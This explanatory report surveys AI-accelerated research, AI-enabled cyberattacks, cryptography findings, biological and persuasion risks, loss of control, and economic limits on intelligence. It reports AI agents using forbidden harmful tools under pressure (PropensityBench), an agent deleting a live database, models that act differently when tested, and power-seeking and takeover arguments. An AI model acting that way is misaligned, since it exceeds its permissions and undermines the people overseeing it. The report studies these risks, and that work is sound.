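Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the acceleration would grow if the trend continued.

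On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

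METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models could plausibly have crossed the threshold sooner, by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version of the same report.

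There is good reason to let expectations count, because a company that waited for benchmarks to show faster progress would act only after the research behind it was finished. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. So the statement is evidence of what Anthropic believes, but outsiders can't judge how well founded that belief is.

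### How much of the speed-up comes from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. This supports the claim that better algorithms lead to better reasoning, but it doesn't show that better reasoning in turn speeds up AI research, because better reasoning could raise test scores without making research any faster.

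Much of the public evidence about AI research concerns code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

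The size of the speed-up indicates how much reasoning the AI systems must be doing. As the previous section explained, AI could double the pace of research by doing only routine work. By the same formula, the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's estimate would require AI to do about 90% of the work, which would be hard without choosing some of the hypotheses and interpreting some of the results. The public evidence is not good enough to distinguish these two cases.

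The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will remain a bottleneck. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and the benefits for users are unclear. His research on AI agents found weaknesses in creativity and judgement, although he accepts that developers may soon overcome them. He was responding to a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which showed that the share of work at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

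Narayanan also worries that researchers who all rely on the same few models will end up with similar ideas, which would lower λ in the growth model. Counting the tasks AI does would not reveal this problem. Comparing the success rates of experiments proposed by AI and by people, using the same amount of computing power, would be more informative.

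## How reasoning ability affects misuse and loss of control

AI systems that reason well enough to speed up research could also help people who want to cause harm. Such a person needs knowledge of the field; access to targets, materials or an audience; and the ability to solve problems that no instructions cover. Reasoning mainly helps with the last of these, so how much an AI system's reasoning adds to the danger depends on what the attacker lacks, which differs between computer networks, biology and persuasion.

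### Cyberattack

Someone attacking software usually finds a flaw in a program and then develops an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not allow. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

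Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each stage separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index like its general one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons that rated the two models as equal used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks. In one of these, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

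The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

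How capable earlier models were is disputed. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A contributor to the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models AISLE tested had received hints, and that leading models missed the same flaws when another company tested them without hints.

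The difference between the two stages makes sense if reasoning matters most when several steps have to fit together. Thousands of copies of a weaker model can each inspect a different part of a program, so extra attempts can partly make up for weaker reasoning. But an exploit may work only if the attacker combines several steps in the right way. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build complete chains of attack. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used the model to check their own software, also found that it could combine minor flaws into a serious one. However, none of these tests separated reasoning from knowledge of code, so more programming practice could explain part of the gain.

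Models that score well on these benchmarks could fail at real attacks. In one benchmark, the testers switched off standard security protections. Defenders can use the same skills, and they often have better access to the code. Still, Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### Cryptography

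Cryptography protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A company can fix a flaw in one program with an update, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every program that uses the same method, and replacing the method can take years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

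OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) reported more serious findings in a joint statement on 5 December. Each said it had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, though they had previously expected this to take several years.

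The US government's position is harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if only a few well-equipped organisations could carry out an attack, but the government has not explained the difference.

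These discoveries are probably the clearest case so far of novel problem-solving producing dangerous knowledge. Cryptographers test their methods by trying to break them, but they had missed these weaknesses, and the models could not have recalled attacks that nobody had published. Cryptography also suits current AI systems because some results are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the secret keys, at least for a weaker version of the method. But checking a small speedup to an attack, such as the AES result, often still requires human experts.

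Outsiders can't judge how large the December advance was, because the companies have not named the affected methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies also will not publish how they found the weaknesses. They have good reason to keep this secret, because a much weaker system or an ordinary programmer may be able to repeat a published attack.

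### Biology

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. An AI system's reasoning could help a beginner work out why an experiment had failed, but it can't supply a laboratory or the manual skill to work in one.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the models would help. Many of the tests consist of questions, which models answer very well. Götting and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did better than PhD-level experts on questions about laboratory work with viruses.

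Evidence from laboratory work is less alarming, although there is much less of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group completed the main set of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of the second. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance.

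Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also took place in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, it shows that a model can answer expert questions without making a beginner competent in the laboratory. New trials are needed to find out whether newer models have closed this gap, because higher scores on written tests can't show that.

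### Persuasion

A persuader needs a convincing message and people who will listen to it, and AI systems can already produce the message. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This does not establish that better reasoning made the difference, because an AI system can also draw on more facts than a person and write faster. An earlier large study by Hackenburg and others found that bigger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basic matters such as staying on topic. Persuasion may therefore require only moderate general ability, with little benefit from more.

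Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, examined the link with general ability more directly. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and found eight of the tests reliable. They also scored each model's capability on two benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each reliable test matched their capability ranking. A negative number means that more capable models tended to rank lower on that test.

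| Task | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Persuade another model to accept a subjective claim | 0.90 |
| Explain why one debate argument is better than another | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get another model to say a chosen word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | 0.50 |
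| Play a con artist asking for donations | −0.04 |
| Convince another model of a false claim | −0.57 |

More capable models more often declined to deceive, so the last result doesn't show that they are worse at it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 declined, openly or indirectly, in 84%. In the attempts that did support the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

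A low score on a manipulation test can reflect strong safeguards in a model that would manipulate very effectively without them. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe such scores as a mixture of ability and willingness. In most cases, the tests also measured the effect on another language model, so they are only indirect evidence about people. A persuasive system would also need an audience, which a political campaign or a fraudster may find harder to get than good arguments.

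### A system acting on its own aims

In all these cases, a person intends the harm. In loss of control, by contrast, an AI system pursues a goal that people did not intend, and they can no longer correct the system. Reasoning matters here because it helps a system pursue any goal, good or bad.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to reduce the average waiting time in its records. A system that reasons poorly might make only a few useful changes to the timetable. A system that reasons better might find a much more efficient timetable, but it might also work out that removing untreated patients from the list lowers the average faster. The mistake is in the goal, not the reasoning, and better reasoning makes that mistake more harmful. Better reasoning could also help the system work out what the hospital really wanted, but the system would act on this only if it aimed to do what the hospital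 wanted.

A capable planner might also seek money, computing power and continued operation without being asked to, because these are useful for many goals, even if it does not value them for their own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system seeks more control depends on its objective and the constraints on it, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI. He limited the concern to systems that combine three properties:

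- Advanced ability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking.
- Planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what the system could gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

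Carlsmith's argument requires a system to have advanced ability, plans of its own and strategic awareness. A system with advanced ability but no plans of its own might answer a dangerous question, but it would not pursue anything after the conversation ended. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it has no model of its owner, its electricity supply or the off switch, so it can't form a plan that involves them. A system with plans and strategic awareness but little ability would usually fail when people resisted. Reasoning contributes directly to ability and planning. It also helps with strategic awareness, although a system needs knowledge of its own situation as well.

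Some AI safety researchers argue that the AI systems hardest to control are those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy without the other two. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose little risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive. For this reason, some researchers suggest using no more intelligence than a task requires.

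The two accounts treat breadth of skill differently. Carlsmith's conditions allow for a system that is exceptional at only a few powerful tasks, as long as it plans and understands its position. The other account counts breadth as part of the danger, because a system with many skills has more ways to respond when people intervene. Neither account gives a measured threshold for any trait. Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes evidence about these traits less reliable.

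### Ability and propensity

If reasoning serves whatever goal is present, better reasoning alone should not make a system safer or more dangerous in its choices. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It gave twelve language models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a system copying itself or acquiring resources). In each scenario, the model could choose between a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The instructions said that both would complete the task and warned of the consequences of using the harmful tool.

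The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to twelve messages that increased the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening financial losses. On average, models used the harmful tool at some point in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

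When asked directly, the models acknowledged in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so poor understanding of the rules does not explain these results. But many relied heavily on the tool's name. When the same tool had a harmless-sounding name but kept its warning, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the models' safe behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. With just twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. LMArena ratings also measure which answers people prefer, which depends only partly on reasoning. The study therefore does not establish that capability and safety are unrelated.

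Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, yet o3 used the harmful tool least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. OpenAI's three reasoning models all used it less often than the company's older GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it about as often as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. This suggests that a company's other training choices strongly affect behaviour, whatever the model's reasoning ability. The test was unusually harsh, because a model could complete the task only by breaking the rules. It measured how well safeguards held under pressure, so the percentages do not indicate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

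### Narrow abilities with powerful access

A critic could object that focusing on reasoning, or on any combination of advanced traits, overlooks simpler ways for AI to cause harm. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software needed no reasoning ability to do this because the firm had given it direct access to the market. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database. It had permission to change the database, so it did not need to outwit anyone.

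Some misuse also requires no reasoning ability from the AI system, such as using image generators to make sexual pictures of real people. UNICEF reported in 2026 that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. This harm comes from cheap tools, easy access to photographs and people willing to abuse both.

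Sienicki and Sienicki support a more general version of the objection, arguing that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. If many hospitals or banks relied on the same flawed model, they could all make the same mistake at once, and switching it off might interrupt services people needed.

The objection is right that serious harm doesn't require strong reasoning, but it applies best where people have already given the system access. An attacker who has to break into a well-defended network, or an AI system that has to overcome people trying to stop it, faces obstacles that a simple program can't work around. Knight Capital's loss was also hundreds of times smaller than the damage that Shevlane and colleagues call extreme, and it stopped growing when staff stopped the software. A narrow system could cause damage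 that large only if it had much more access or if people could not stop it in time.

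## What limits the return to more reasoning

A system that reasons extremely well may achieve little because it lacks data, equipment or permission to act, and even a simple program can do great damage if it has enough access.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from using a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way and work out which other inputs become scarce once it is plentiful. By "intelligence" he means general problem-solving ability, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Anything that limits the return to all of these together also limits the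 return to reasoning.

### Five limiting factors

One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each with three months of laboratory work and three months of planning and analysis. It would take five years. A system that did all the planning and analysis instantly would only cut this to two and a half years. It could save more time by choosing better experiments. If five were enough, the project would take 15 months.

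A lack of data is another limit. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A better reasoner might think of more theories but could not tell which was true without more data.

Some things are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, then the forecast is useful for about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten days.

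Amodei's fourth factor is human constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and government behaviour. He thinks regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work technically. The last factor is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

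#### Getting round the limits

Amodei argues that many of these limits are firm in the short run but weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to get around them. Scientists might develop a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator to collect the missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials. But physical laws stay fixed, and chaotic systems remain hard to predict.

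His main evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives three reasons:

- A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
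- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often began with little money, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than resources.

The CRISPR example is the most persuasive, because it suggests that the missing piece was mostly an idea. The first reason is weaker, since early success also brings a scientist money, equipment and good students. The examples may also be skewed by selection, because discoveries that came late for lack of an idea make better stories than those that had to wait for a new microscope. Even if discoveries came ten times as fast, patients would still have to wait for trials of each new treatment.

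Some readers of the essay think Amodei is too cautious. They object that he describes systems only somewhat smarter than the best human scientists and gives no reason why progress should stop there. A much smarter system could probably overcome some limits sooner, but until it found a substitute for growing cells, it would still have to wait for them to grow.

### A model with two inputs

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the idea of limiting factors into an economic model. They divide production into a physical input and an intelligence input. Intelligence tasks are those that people can do remotely. The physical input includes machines and manual work, but also skilled work that requires someone to be present, such as surgery or classroom teaching. In a school, better teaching materials improve lessons only up to a point,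 because a teacher still has to manage the class. Output is

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input and τ (tau) is the weight of the physical input. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to the physical input, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of intelligence to physical input by about σ%.

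With equal weights and P fixed at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1 and Y = 2/(1 + 1/I). Raising intelligence from 1 to 10 then increases output from 1 to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output only to 1.98. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2. With an elasticity of 2, Y = ((1 + √I)/2)², so the same increases in intelligence raise output to 4.3 and then 30, and output has no ceiling.

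| Elasticity of substitution | Output when I = 1 | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 are illustrations. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which they take from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing, because nobody has directly measured substitution between physical and intelligence inputs.

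If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and ρ is negative, so the intelligence term shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and the fixed physical term sets a ceiling on output. If σ is above 1, the intelligence term grows without limit, so enough intelligence can make up for any shortage of physical input. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth and someone who expects a modest boost may therefore agree about how capable AI will become and disagree only about σ.

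#### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling can be high. In their simulations, Kording and Marinescu give the physical input a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. With that weight and their elasticity of 0.6, raising intelligence from 1 to 100 increases output from 1 to 8.7, and the ceiling is 11.2. An elevenfold increase would transform any economy. But they chose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages and did not estimate it from data. A weight of 0.2 implies that 80% of income goes to intelligence at the starting point, which seems too high, since they also report that manual occupations alone receive 30% of earnings.

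Doubling the physical input, P, also doubles the ceiling. American capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate that would double the ceiling about every 21 years. Cheap, capable robots could raise it much faster. Kording and Marinescu doubt this will happen soon, because the price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years and is now falling more slowly, while the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months.

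#### The evidence for saturation

Kording and Marinescu call the flattening of output "intelligence saturation" and cite several pieces of evidence for it. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. A study of gifted children that began in the 1920s rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQs were too low. Computers and communications technology became much cheaper but added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak. A Danish study found that chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across the whole workforce.

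This evidence supports diminishing returns better than it supports a ceiling. Returns diminish in the model even when σ is 2. An extra unit of intelligence then adds 0.5 to output at first, and its contribution gradually falls towards 0.25. To establish a ceiling, researchers would have to show that the contribution falls towards zero. The findings about individuals also cover only the narrow range of human ability, and the chatbots in those studies were far weaker than current systems.

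The strongest reply to Kording and Marinescu is that σ may rise over time. They acknowledge that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a computer simulation replaces a crash test. In one of their simulations, σ is 1.33 and the ceiling disappears. Amodei has a similar view, that intelligence is limited at first but is later used to get around the limits. If σ does rise, estimates of it from past decades are a better guide to the first few years of very capable AI than to later ones.

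### Bottlenecks in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to a research project. People do some of the project's many tasks and machines do the others, with "machines" including microscopes and computers as well as AI. In his main example, the tasks are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, and machines, buildings and materials account for one-third of spending. He then asks what happens if machines become infinitely good at everything they already do.

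If infinitely good AI can do all of the machines' tasks, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delays in those tasks makes the project 1.5 times as fast, and the money that had gone to machines can then pay for 1.5 times as much human work (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If the AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and particle accelerators, progress becomes just 1.44 times as fast.

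The result changes if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. When machines are infinitely good at all their tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (⅔ · h)²

where h is the share of current human tasks that people still have to do.

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
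| 90% | 225 times |

So extending AI to more tasks matters more than making it extremely good at a few. Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With these numbers, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to do that, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80% of them, machines would only need to become about ten times as productive as they are now.

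If a model already does the statistics in a research project well, better reasoning about statistics adds little, but better reasoning that lets it take over the design of experiments, which people had to do before, adds a great deal. A rise in a reasoning score doesn't show which of these has happened.

#### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones has more direct evidence for his elasticity than Kording and Marinescu have for theirs. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that the contributions were complements in every field, with a typical elasticity of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of people, and AI systems may combine with people differently.

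His other evidence comes from past improvements in research tools. A computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold made it far easier to predict the shapes of proteins, but it has not sped up drug design very much overall. These examples show that a field can speed up very little despite huge gains at one task. They are weaker evidence about a system that improves at many tasks at once, as the breadth premise suggests a system with better reasoning would.

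Jones expects the limits to differ between fields. He thinks extremely capable AI could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design. The gains could be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. The run of mathematical proofs in 2026 and the faster progress in AI research both fit this prediction.

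Even if AI greatly sped up research in some fields, slower fields could also hold back the economy as a whole, just as curing heart disease would extend lives only until people died of something else. Jones therefore doubts that economic growth will become ten times as fast unless AI can take over most research tasks in most fields.

Strong bottlenecks would rule out a sudden transformation, but even a much smaller effect on growth could lead to a large one over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

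Researchers can estimate how much of a field AI could take over by breaking the field's work into tasks and testing AI on each. Jones gives the example of PaperBench, a benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI system completed 21% of them. AI has improved so quickly since then that researchers would need to repeat such tests often. They would also need to include tasks that are harder to grade than replication.

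### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

The limits discussed so far come from a shortage of something other than intelligence. François Chollet suggests that intelligence itself has a maximum, and that people may already be fairly close to it. In March 2026 he wrote that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. He doesn't claim that individual people have reached the limit.

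This view fits Chollet's earlier definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Efficiency can have a maximum. Suppose one player thinks of a number from 1 to a million and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Guessing the numbers one at a time may take hundreds of thousands of questions, while halving the range each time takes at most 20. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because each answer contains only so much information. A more intelligent player would therefore have no advantage over one who already halves the range.

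Few real problems have such a clear limit, so it is hard to tell how close people are to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many areas people are already near the limit, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction can be tested, and it is more useful than a general claim about intelligence. They accept that chess is different, since AI plays it far better than any person.

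The evidence from other fields is mixed. Although the weather is chaotic, Google DeepMind's hurricane model improved on earlier forecasts, so forecasters had not yet reached the limit of what can be predicted. In 2026, AI also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But this may be partly due to speed and the number of attempts, which Chollet does not count as intelligence.

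Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools such as notes and computers. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but finds Chollet's argument "mostly wrong". Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, takes the idea of a limit more seriously, and says he had suggested something similar a year earlier. But he gives three reasons why AI could still greatly raise productivity:

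- Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres, whereas the number of people grows slowly or shrinks.
- AI could collect practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes exceptionally smooth mirrors using small techniques spread among many employees, and no single person knows them all. Systems that analysed data from sensors throughout a factory might find and improve such techniques quickly.
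- Some patterns in nature or society may be too complicated for people to understand but regular enough for AI to use. Smith calls these "cloud laws" and points out that language models write fluently although linguists never found a simple set of rules for doing so.

The first two do not require AI to be more intelligent than people, so they could be true even if Chollet is right. The third conflicts with his view that groups of people with good tools can match AI. It is also the most speculative, because fluent language is only one example and nobody knows how many other fields resemble it.

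Even if Chollet's limit holds and AI systems never become more intelligent than the best human experts, a million copies of a system at that level, each working many times as fast as a person, would have enormous effects.

### The pace of organisations

Even a system with all the data and equipment it needs has little effect until people use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

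Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group identifies the right bottleneck but stops its analysis too soon. They would next ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could work faster without approving unsafe drugs.

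The evidence for slow adoption is strongest in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, partly because systems often do worse in practice than in tests. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Better reasoning might produce a better tool, but hospitals would still have good reason to test it carefully before trusting it.

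Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If this gap persists, organisations will still need people for the open-ended work. But the result could soon change because developers release new models every few months, so the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

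Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligent AI will remove every bottleneck, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. Their example is the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, with a link to Amodei's essay. The label doesn't fit Amodei well, because he lists human constraints among his limiting factors and discusses how to ease them. He and his critics disagree mainly about speed. Amodei thinks most diseases could be defeated within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, if everything goes right. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to take longer, and think reforming them needs much more attention than it gets.

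Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion reports that although most people used AI daily by mid-2026, American employment had not been significantly disrupted and productivity growth was good but not amazing. This gives some support to those who expect a slow transition, but it covers only a short period. Large effects could still come later, as they did with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked.

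Organisations also differ in how quickly they can put better reasoning to use. A hospital has to consider patients, regulators and insurers. An AI company that uses its own models to write code faces far fewer obstacles, which helps explain why AI research has sped up before most other work. A small group of criminals faces fewer still, since it needs nobody's approval and does not mind if its tools sometimes fail. Slow organisations may therefore delay the benefits of better reasoning more than the harms. They can also make some harms worse, because a hospital that takes months to install a security update is an easier target. Kapoor and colleagues want society to get better at withstanding such harms and recovering from them. They consider this the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

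## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Slow organisations and scarce equipment limit what people can achieve with an AI system they control. Some writers worry about a system so much more intelligent than people that it could take control from them. They point to humans, who came to dominate the Earth although many animals are stronger and faster.

### The argument from human dominance

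In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes human dominance to the brain. He uses "intelligence" to mean a wide range of mental abilities, including creativity and social intuition as well as academic skill. He suggests that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, because every invention and scientific theory has had to come from a human mind. Machines with much better minds than ours could gain the kind of advantage over us that we have over other animals.

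Bostrom expects machines to have several advantages over humans. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A mind running at that rate would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, although fast parts do not guarantee a fast mind. Machines might also have a better design and better methods of learning, which he thinks could matter even more than speed. Engineers can also copy a program, and each new copy starts with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas a child needs many years to learn what adults know.

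Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book.

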